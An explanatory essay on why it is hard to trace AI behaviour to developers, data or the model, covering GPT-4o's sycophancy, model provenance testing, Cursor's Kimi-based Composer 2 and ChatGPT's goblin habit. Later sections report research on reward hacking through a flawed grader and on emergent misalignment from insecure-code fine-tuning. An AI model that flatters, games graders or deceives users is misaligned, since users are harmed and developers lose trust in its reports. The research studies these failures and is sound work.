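# Why it is hard to tell where an AI system's behaviour comes from

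## The question and the parts of a system it concerns

In work on artificial intelligence, attribution means saying which causes produced a system's behaviour and how much each contributed. The question usually comes up after an ordinary event, such as a chatbot giving a strange answer. People tend to attribute the answer to the developers who built the chatbot, the data it learned from, or the chatbot itself. Engineers ask what caused it so that they can repair the fault, and courts and regulators ask because they may have to decide who pays for it.

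With conventional software, an investigator can often read the instructions that programmers wrote and find the faulty one. This isn't possible with a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A training process set those numbers, and no person chose them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems under-specified because they reach goals without an explicit set of instructions.

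In late April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Sycophancy is the usual name for this eagerness to please. To see where such a change could come from, one has to know how a model gets from raw text to a product.

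### From raw text to a deployed product

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers a very large collection of text, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training adjusts the weights, written θ, to lower the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. Training works through the collection in many small steps, and each step typically makes slight changes to a large share of the weights. The final weights are the sum of all these changes, and no label links any one weight to any one document.

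The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, makes it behave more like one. At OpenAI, the examples are ideal responses written by humans or existing models. When an older model wrote them, the new model can pick up its habits, and those behaviours then originate in the older model.

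In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, scores them, and updates the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score is the reward signal, and in practice a developer combines several of them, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on. In the simplest scheme the total is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, so adding a term reduces the relative influence of the others. OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April 2025. It had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believes its changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

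The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, and everything else that shapes an answer is supplied when the model is used. The deploying company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Many products also fetch documents from a store and add them to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, so that it can take actions over many steps, and the result of each action becomes further input. The input also includes the user's message and, in some products, notes from earlier conversations. All this text forms the context window. The model uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers.

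Instructions from these sources can conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks them by authority, and some of its rules cannot be overridden by users or by the companies building on the model. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and those companies except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer reply. An insulting answer may therefore be what somebody requested, and anyone who sees only a screenshot of the answer cannot know whether it was. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a roast, a request that should generally override the default against abuse.

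At each step a different party decides and a different record remains.

| Step | Who decides | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer, who selects text that others wrote for other purposes | Training data, code, logs and weights, usually in the developer's hands alone |
| Fine-tuning | The developer or a company that adapts the model, and whoever writes the examples | The example set and saved copies of the weights |
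| Reinforcement learning | The developer, who picks and weights the reward signals, and the people whose ratings feed them | Scores and training settings, again with the developer |
| System prompt | The deploying company | A short text, if the company keeps old versions |
| Retrieved documents | The deploying company, and anyone able to edit the documents | A store that changes constantly, so that a copy shows one moment |
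| Tools | The deploying company and the user, who grant permissions | A trace of actions, where the software keeps one |
| User input | The user | Conversation logs, if logging was on |

These records differ greatly in how long they last. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine layers of evidence from the shortest-lived to the most stable, adapting an older rule for seizing evidence from ordinary computers. The model's intermediate calculations, held in the memory of the chips that run it, come first, since the next request may overwrite them. The assembled context window comes next, and it usually vanishes with the request unless someone logged it. Weights and training data are among the most stable. According to the paper, the durable evidence is often the best guide to a cause, but it usually stays with the provider, out of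 reach of the party that first noticed the harm. How much of the short-lived evidence survives depends on whether someone had switched on recording before anything went wrong.

### Developers, data or the system

The sycophancy case shows that the data, the developers and the system can all be correct answers for the same event. The data is one answer, since clicks on a thumbs-up button can favour agreeable responses. The developers are another, since OpenAI's staff decided to turn those clicks into a reward signal. They also decided to launch the update because it had good test results and users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The third answer is the updated system itself, which after training tended to flatter even people who had never clicked the button. Developers choose the data, and the system is the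 product of both, so the cause now lies in the system, and the developers and the data explain how it got there.

Behaviour that results from a developer's choice may still be unintended. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. OpenAI argues that publishing such a target helps people tell a bug from a feature. That seems right, although the target is evidence only of what the company says it wants. In the same account, OpenAI concedes that nobody can keep the full set of behaviours and the training process in their head.

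The April update also combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. If so, even OpenAI could not have traced the sycophancy to a single change. Nor does a fix at one step show that the problem began there. OpenAI mitigated much of the harm by editing the system prompt, the day before it began returning to the earlier model, although by the company's own account the fault came from training.

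Agents add further possible sources of behaviour, because more components sit between the model's weights and the outcome. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) argues for assigning behaviour to a particular layer of the system, and proposes stress tests that vary an agent's role, goals, memory and interaction partners. A pattern that survives all of these changes is more likely to come from the weights than one that disappears with a new role. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, sorts individual actions into four categories: the user instructed the action directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is inconclusive. Because a model's output is partly random, even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. And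 if the agent did initiate an action, there is still the question of which training made it likely to do so.

### Cause, blame and liability

Someone who asks who is responsible for a strange answer may want an explanation, somebody to blame or somebody to sue. Porter and colleagues distinguish these kinds of responsibility using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. An actor has causal responsibility for an event it helped cause. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a safety engineer's duty to test a product. Legal liability exposes an actor to punishment or a claim for compensation. Moral responsibility can mean either being the author of an event, and so having to justify it, or deserving blame for it.

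Their standard for causal responsibility is deliberately low. An actor must have been a cause, but not necessarily the only or main one. They suggest the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose that a million approving clicks helped to make a model sycophantic and that half as many would have done the same. No single click made the difference, yet each one passes the test because it belongs to some set of clicks just large enough to have the effect, in which every click is needed. By this standard, almost everyone who contributed to the system is a cause of what it did.

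Causation is generally necessary for blame and liability, but not sufficient for either. For an event to be morally attributable to an actor, the actor must have caused it, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. In negligence law, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lies within the scope of the duty. The role of causation is more complicated where the law makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs.

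The person who clicked the thumbs-up button helped cause the behaviour but is not morally or legally responsible for it. OpenAI is harder to excuse morally, because its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the launch, and the company later said that launching was "the wrong call". Whether OpenAI would also be legally liable would depend on who was injured, how, and what duty the company owed that person.

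On this account, an AI system such as the chatbot can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have moral or legal duties, be liable or be blamed. Porter and colleagues reason that no legal system recognises AI systems as persons and that these systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. They present this as the standard view, though an earlier version of their paper mentions scholars who would hold machines responsible in some weaker sense. If the standard view is right, "the system did it" can be a correct answer about the cause and still leave open who should be held responsible, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

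It also helps to specify what an actor is said to be responsible for. In the earlier version's example, a doctor may be responsible for acting on an AI system's reading of a scan, but not for the threshold at which its makers trained it to flag a scan as high-risk. Confusing cause with blame also creates practical problems. The paper cites guidance from NHS England, part of the British health service, that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame. The paper replies that nobody can learn how a harm came about without talking about causes, and that the remedy is to remember how little being a cause implies.

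### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when an observer cannot learn why it produced an output. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, argued in her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* that the word "opacity" covers three different obstacles.

One reason is deliberate secrecy. A company may withhold its training data or the weighting of its reward signals to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. Because the information exists, the remedy is to disclose it, either to the public or to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

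Lack of technical skill can also make it hard to tell where a system's behaviour comes from. A man whose loan application was rejected by a bank's model might obtain the model's code and logs through a court, but still not understand the decision because he cannot read them. He would need training or, more realistically, an expert working on his behalf, rather than more disclosure.

Burrell's remaining kind of opacity comes from the scale and form of learned models, and it affects even experts with full access. Her example was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain a digit by its parts, such as a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into steps that people would recognise. Experts can inspect all its weights and still not have an explanation. Research into methods that translate a model's workings into human terms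 could help, as could using a simpler model where explanations matter most.

The sycophancy episode separates this last obstacle from the others fairly clearly. OpenAI had access to its own records and plenty of skill. Yet four days after it began to withdraw the update, it could offer only an early assessment, qualified with "may have" and "likely", and it was still working to understand what had gone wrong. People outside the company faced the same obstacle, and secrecy also left them no way to check even this tentative account. A law forcing companies to publish their records could therefore end the secrecy and still leave much of the puzzle unsolved.

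### Levels of access

How much of this an investigator faces depends on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define three levels of access. White-box access means having the weights and the training records, as the developer usually does. Grey-box access means having only deployment records, such as logs, system prompts and traces of tool use, as a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually does. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. An outside observer, meaning anyone who did not build the system and lacks its weights, training data and internal records, typically starts with black-box access. These levels are idealised, and real investigators often have a mixture, such as the weights without the training data.

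Other writers classify access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as some of its activations, and counts training data and documentation separately as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, also notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data. An auditor who reports white-box access may therefore have had only the weights, which allow close study of what a model computes now but reveal little about which documents, examples or ratings made it that way.

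## How many organisations build one system

Many companies start from a model that another organisation trained, and that organisation may have bought part of its training data. Each organisation therefore usually knows only part of why the finished product behaves as it does. An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data may find that the company under audit never had the data either.

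### Many hands

This problem is older than machine learning. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who works on the ethics of technology, described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm that computer systems cause. One is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the most visible cause of a harm is often far from the decision that led to it. Within a company, separate teams write different parts of a program and borrow code from outsiders. The program also depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. The other three barriers are the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them.

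*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, examined how the barriers to accountability apply to machine learning and found that more people are involved than before. Different people may define the task, choose the data, pick a type of model, train many versions, select the best by some measure and monitor it after release. A bias can enter with the data and grow when somebody later selects a model. Developers also build on models that other companies trained, so a single component may already be the work of many people.

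Bugs are also treated differently in a learned model, because it is expected to make some mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a model detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers can dismiss a missed tumour as an expected error, and nobody then asks whether a choice about data or design caused it. But an error rate describes many outputs and does not explain any one of them. Developers can also attribute differences in performance to chance, because changing only the order in which a tumour-detection model sees its training examples can noticeably change how well it performs.

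Ownership adds to the deliberate secrecy that Burrell described, because companies cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harms through borrowed models as "an addressable technical challenge", though their account of the barriers might suggest less hope.

### What each firm can see

Nissenbaum was thinking of organisations that assembled a finished program, often using parts made by others. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this description is out of date. A company now commonly rents a component as a service and sends data to it whenever the product runs, while the supplier keeps control of the component and can change it. One example they mention is exam-monitoring software, bought by universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If such a service recognises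 some groups of people poorly, every product built on it has the same fault, and the firms selling those products may not know until something unexpected happens.

They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see of the chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The chain can also differ from one run to the next. For example, a face in a video may trigger a call to another company's service to identify the person, and the result may trigger a further call to record an alert. It may become clear only afterwards which firms took part, so an investigator needs a record of that run as well as a diagram of the product.

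Suppose a lettings agency's chatbot tells a tenant that she may stop paying rent until the agency repairs her boiler. Withholding rent in this way is lawful in some places, but not where she lives.

A data vendor collected posts from legal advice forums, removed the web addresses and dates to tidy the files, and sold the text. The developer of the base model therefore could not tell which country a post came from. It trained the model on the posts and much other text, then published the weights but kept the data and logs private. A legal software firm downloaded the weights without knowing that the posts existed. It fine-tuned the model on several thousand sample answers, written to sound sympathetic to tenants, and sold access to the result under its own brand name.

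The agency that bought this access therefore knew neither the base model nor the sample answers. It connected the chatbot to a search tool for housing law, whose provider returned passages without the dates they were last updated. It also wrote a system prompt that told the chatbot to answer directly and not to refer people to lawyers. The tenant saw only the answer. She had not mentioned where she lived in her question, which also helps explain the answer.

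Each party could check its own work and find little wrong with it. The forum posts may have been accurate for the people who wrote them, and the sample answers may have contained no legal errors. If the tenant complains, the agency may edit its system prompt and take no further action, so the base-model developer never learns that the same posts could mislead the users of another product.

### How models descend from other models

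The legal software firm's model is a descendant of the base model, and there are several ways to produce one. In fine-tuning, the new weights are the old weights plus a change:

θ_child = θ_parent + Δ.

Subtracting the parent model's weights from the child's shows what further training changed, but not which examples caused the change. Someone who has only the child cannot separate what it inherited from what was changed later, and its weights carry no label identifying the parent.

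Merging combines the weights of existing models without any further training. In its simplest form it takes a weighted average of two models, usually ones that descend from the same base:

θ_merged = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

Merging two models can take minutes on an ordinary computer, and it leaves no training log because no training takes place. If the merged model does something that neither original model did, the training records of both may contain no sign of it. Developers can also splice models together by copying some layers from one and training the rest separately.

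Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn to match them by lowering

Σ p_teacher(x) log [p_teacher(x) / p_student(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. If only the teacher's text is available, the student learns to predict that text as it would any other. The student may have begun from its own random weights, in which case it shares none of the teacher's. As with OpenAI's model-written examples, it can still pick up the teacher's habits, sometimes including ones that a reader of the text would not notice. Of the three methods, distillation leaves the least behind to find, since a set of answers looks like any other text unless somebody recorded which model wrote them.

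### Comparing weights

When nobody has kept or disclosed a record of a model's origins, an investigator can try to recover it from the models themselves. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the weights of two models to test whether both were trained from the same random initial weights.

Their method relies on the order of the units inside a layer being arbitrary. A layer may contain thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. Swapping two units, along with their connections to the next step, doesn't change the function the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 50 in one model to resemble unit 50 in a model that began from different random numbers. But in a fine-tuned child, unit 50 usually still resembles unit 50 of the parent.

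The simplest version of the test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them T times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the real order should match no better than a shuffled one. Leaving ties aside, the p-value, meaning the probability of so close a match between unrelated models, is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1),

where k is the number of shuffled versions that match at least as well as the real one. With 99 shuffles it cannot fall below 0.01, however obvious the relationship is.

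A quicker version pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It then checks whether the pairs come out in the original order. If π(i) is the partner of unit i and the layer has h units, the check uses Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / [h(h² − 1)],

which is 1 when every unit pairs with its namesake and close to 0 when the pairing is random. Statisticians know how r behaves under chance, so no shuffling is necessary, and the p-values from all the layers can be combined into one.

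Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified every related pair, with p-values too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷), while unrelated pairs gave unremarkable values such as 0.36 and 0.60. It still linked Llemma to its parent, Llama 2, after a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B. Two models trained on the same data but from different random starts came out as unrelated.

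These p-values are exact only if the two models have the same architecture and at least one of them was trained in a way that treats all units alike regardless of position, as standard training does. A developer whose own model meets the training condition can therefore test a rival's model without trusting the rival and still control the risk of a false accusation. The test does not control the risk of missing a real descendant, because anyone can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

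The researchers designed a more robust test for this. In many current models, a layer computes two sets of values for the same units and multiplies them together, so anyone who wants to hide the parent must shuffle both sets in the same way. The robust test pairs the units by one set, pairs them again by the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It no longer has a mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread much as true p-values would be, and its results on the related pairs were practically zero. They stayed that low when the researchers replaced a layer of a descendant and retrained that layer from scratch. The test also works across architectures and on parts of models, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

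This comparison requires both sets of weights, so an outside observer cannot use it. It also does not cover distillation into a student that began from different random weights than its teacher, because Zhu and colleagues define the two models as independent. A merged model would presumably still match the base model its parents share, but the match alone would not show how much it took from each parent.

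### Comparing outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the ability to send prompts to a model and read the replies. They give a suspect model g and a possible parent f the same T random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it in the same way. They then calculate how often the first token of the two replies agrees:

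μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

No value of μ proves descent on its own, since unrelated models also agree some of the time. The researchers therefore measure how often g agrees with control models known not to be its ancestors. They declare f the parent only if it agrees with g significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

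The researchers tested the method on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters (weights). When it identified a model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95% of the time, and it found 80 to 90% of the derived models. That is useful for screening a large collection, but would be weak evidence on its own for an accusation. The 5% significance level accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two independent medical models may agree because they learned from similar material, and controls that are too unlike the suspected parent can make ordinary agreement look suspicious. A control descended from the parent, or very heavy fine-tuning, can hide a real relationship.

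Agreement is also symmetrical, so μ cannot be used to tell which model came first. Two models derived from the same parent may look like parent and child if nobody thought to include the actual parent. The evaluation mostly assumed that the person who customised the model was not trying to escape detection, but someone who knew about the test could add noise to the outputs.

Zhu and colleagues found another reason for caution when they directly compared the output probabilities of their Llama models. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 but differed more from it than some independently trained models did. The control models used by Nikolić and colleagues probably avoid part of this problem, because a suspect model that has become much less like its parent is likely to have become less like the controls too.

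Newer tests learn more from a suspect model's text by using more information about the possible source. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that models tend to remember later training examples better than earlier ones. If a suspect model, or even a body of text, reflects the order of the first developer's training examples, it is unlikely to be independent of that training. The method can control the rate of false accusations exactly if the order was random, but it requires the first developer's training record. *Stemma* (2026) requires the source model's scores for each possible next token, but only ordinary replies from the suspect. It also allows for the suspect to be a finished product with its own deployment settings. It assumes that the product's provider may know how the method works but not which prompts it uses.

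These requirements suit a developer looking for copies of its own model. A customer who wants to know what is inside a product must first guess the right source, and can then run such a test only if that source is open enough to provide the required information.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-documented recent discovery of a hidden base model came from network traffic rather than from these statistics. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer who goes by the name Fynn routed the tool's traffic through his own computer and found a request with a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" evidently stood for reinforcement learning.

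Cursor's staff confirmed the connection within hours, and a co-founder acknowledged that it had been a mistake to leave it out of the announcement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base, which confirms the link independently of the intercepted label. The discovery depended on luck, because according to Fynn, Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and the company soon blocked it again. If the label had been different, an outsider would have had to test the model's outputs. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, some 250 times as many as the largest models in the evaluation by Nikolić and colleagues, and Cursor had changed it a great deal.

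The reports are less clear about how much Cursor changed the base model. A Cursor employee said that the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the total. VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported this as a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, whereas The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported it as a quarter of the pretraining. On either reading, the figure measures training effort and doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from the base. Cursor's own training concentrated on code, so Composer 2's knowledge of Roman history, for example, could still come almost entirely from Moonshot.

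Even the coding habits have more than one possible origin. Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large dataset, mostly of code, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for correct code and additional rewards for style and communication. During that stage, its researchers noticed that the model had begun leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal instead of its other tools. They sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour. A customer who noticed a similar habit in the finished product could not have told whether it came from Moonshot's training, Cursor's data or one of these corrections, and before the disclosure would not have known to consider Moonshot.

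### Contracts and documentation

Companies can avoid much of this investigation by keeping records and passing them on. Cooper and colleagues recommend licences that spell out appropriate reuse, agreed standards of care for datasets and models, and audits at every stage of development. These audits would help to connect a later harm with the step that produced it. For the lettings chatbot, one contract might require the data vendor to keep the country and date of every post, and another might require the legal software firm to name its base model.

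Cobbe and colleagues are more doubtful. The usual documents, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards for models, describe single points in the chain, but an investigator also needs to know how the points connect. They suggest tracking data as it moves between firms, legally requiring firms to disclose their arrangements, and having providers ask customers how they intend to use a service. They also observe that large providers write the contracts, which tend to disclaim responsibility for what happens through a service and let the provider change or withdraw it at will. Small customers can rarely negotiate these terms.

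Neither paper measures whether documentation makes causes easier to find, and the evidence from elsewhere is modest. Zhu and colleagues could check their test because the ancestry of their 21 models was public, which shows that a model's lineage can remain known through several rounds of fine-tuning when developers record it. Nikolić and colleagues had more trouble with a larger collection of models that they assembled automatically, and they rated its ancestry information as less well verified.

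Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The firms that signed the contracts therefore knew that Cursor's model was built on Kimi, but the contracts did not pass that information on to Cursor's customers. Disclosure has since improved, but only partly. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi's weights, and lists Cursor's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

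## How training produces behaviour that nobody specified

Even if Cursor and all its suppliers published their training data, neither a customer nor Cursor could work out from it how Composer 2 would behave. Developers can state what they want from a model and read its training examples, but training sometimes produces habits that appear in neither. One such habit spread through ChatGPT by accident, and researchers have deliberately produced others to study how they arise.

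### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

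The habit grew with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI sorted ChatGPT's live conversations by the personality users had selected. In the system prompt for one option, called Nerdy, OpenAI asked the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI suspected the training behind that personality, because a general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

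OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the responses with these words. OpenAI had decided to reward a playful style, but its scoring also favoured metaphors with creatures in them, which nobody had intended.

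This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not elsewhere, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they might also have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% of other responses. Because mentions would still have been much rarer in other responses, the habit would have seemed specific to the Nerdy personality even as it spread beyond it.

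Reused outputs offered it another route. When responses from reinforcement learning become fine-tuning examples, a tic that earned a high score can return as something to imitate. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, as well as a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave the model an instruction in Codex never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

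To trace the goblins to a reward signal, the company needed live traffic sorted by personality, scored responses from reinforcement learning, samples from successive points in training, and the fine-tuning data for the next model. Users noticed the goblins but could not have found the cause without this data. The account of the diagnosis is the company's own, and The Decoder's report relies on it.

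OpenAI has fairly direct evidence that the reward favoured creatures, but weaker evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy to the rest of ChatGPT. The two rates would also have risen together if something else in training had favoured creatures everywhere. Retraining the model without that reward would separate these explanations, but OpenAI describes no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

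Of the three candidate sources, the goblins are mainly evidence for the developers, because they chose the reward. But knowing what the developers intended would not have helped anyone predict the result. By the time of GPT-5.5, the training data was also a cause, because it included examples containing the words. Models had written those examples, though, so the data's effect also traces back to the reward.

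### When a habit stays local and when it spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, independently tested how much such a habit spreads to prompts it wasn't trained under. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example, and then tested the models under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, a role much like Nerdy, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

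Zhao and colleagues studied 120 fine-tuned models and found that habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default, which is how it behaves with no system prompt. They suggest that training in such a state changes something that all the model's roles share.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which the habit began under a distinctive prompt and spread anyway. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, while these goblin models learned from examples. A model's earlier training may also matter. When the researchers first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, and then under more distinctive prompts, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. A model that had already learned from reused, goblin-filled answers might spread the habit in a similar way, which would be consistent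 with OpenAI's feedback loop.

The same researchers also ran a reinforcement learning experiment that produced more worrying behaviour. They had Qwen3-4B solve programming problems and left a known flaw in the grader, which let the model supply its own test and accepted any test that ran without an error. Exploiting a flaw like this to earn reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. All the training used one system prompt, which cast the model as a programmer. The model never cheated before this training. Afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

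The last of these results was caused by a flaw in a grader that operated under a different prompt, but somebody who saw only that result might conclude that the model was defying its instructions for reasons of its own. The researchers largely prevented the problem by penalising changes in how the model answered without a system prompt. The penalty cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried and kept the gains in correct answers, and nobody had to detect the cheating first. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model.

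### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In these experiments, the habit spread to new situations without changing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce quite different kinds. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers want, which here includes expressing a wish to harm people or recommending crimes.

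"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) reports the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the reply did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about subjects unrelated to programming.

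The researchers made two control datasets to find out what in the data caused this. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes these datasets and uses them again.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the model replies | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Code with a hidden flaw | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Sound code | No |
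| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | The same flawed code | Not on ordinary questions |

The educational set is the most useful for tracing where the behaviour comes from. It contains the same replies as the insecure set, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the difference between the resulting models. Betley and colleagues proposed that the user's request changes what the reply implies about the assistant, because an assistant that supplies flawed code is helping a teacher who asked for it but deceiving a programmer who didn't.

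How often the insecure model misbehaved depends on which questions it was asked. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and a coherent answer that scores below 30 for alignment usually counts as misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

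Later work also suggests that the educational control, which gives the insecure code a legitimate purpose, reduces misalignment a good deal but does not always remove it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on this control still write insecure code about as often as the others. Dubiński and colleagues gave them ordinary questions wrapped in a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without the wrapping. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed close to zero either way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a further study in which the educational models were somewhat misaligned even without such a prompt, and concludes that this control is "a graded quantity, not a floor".

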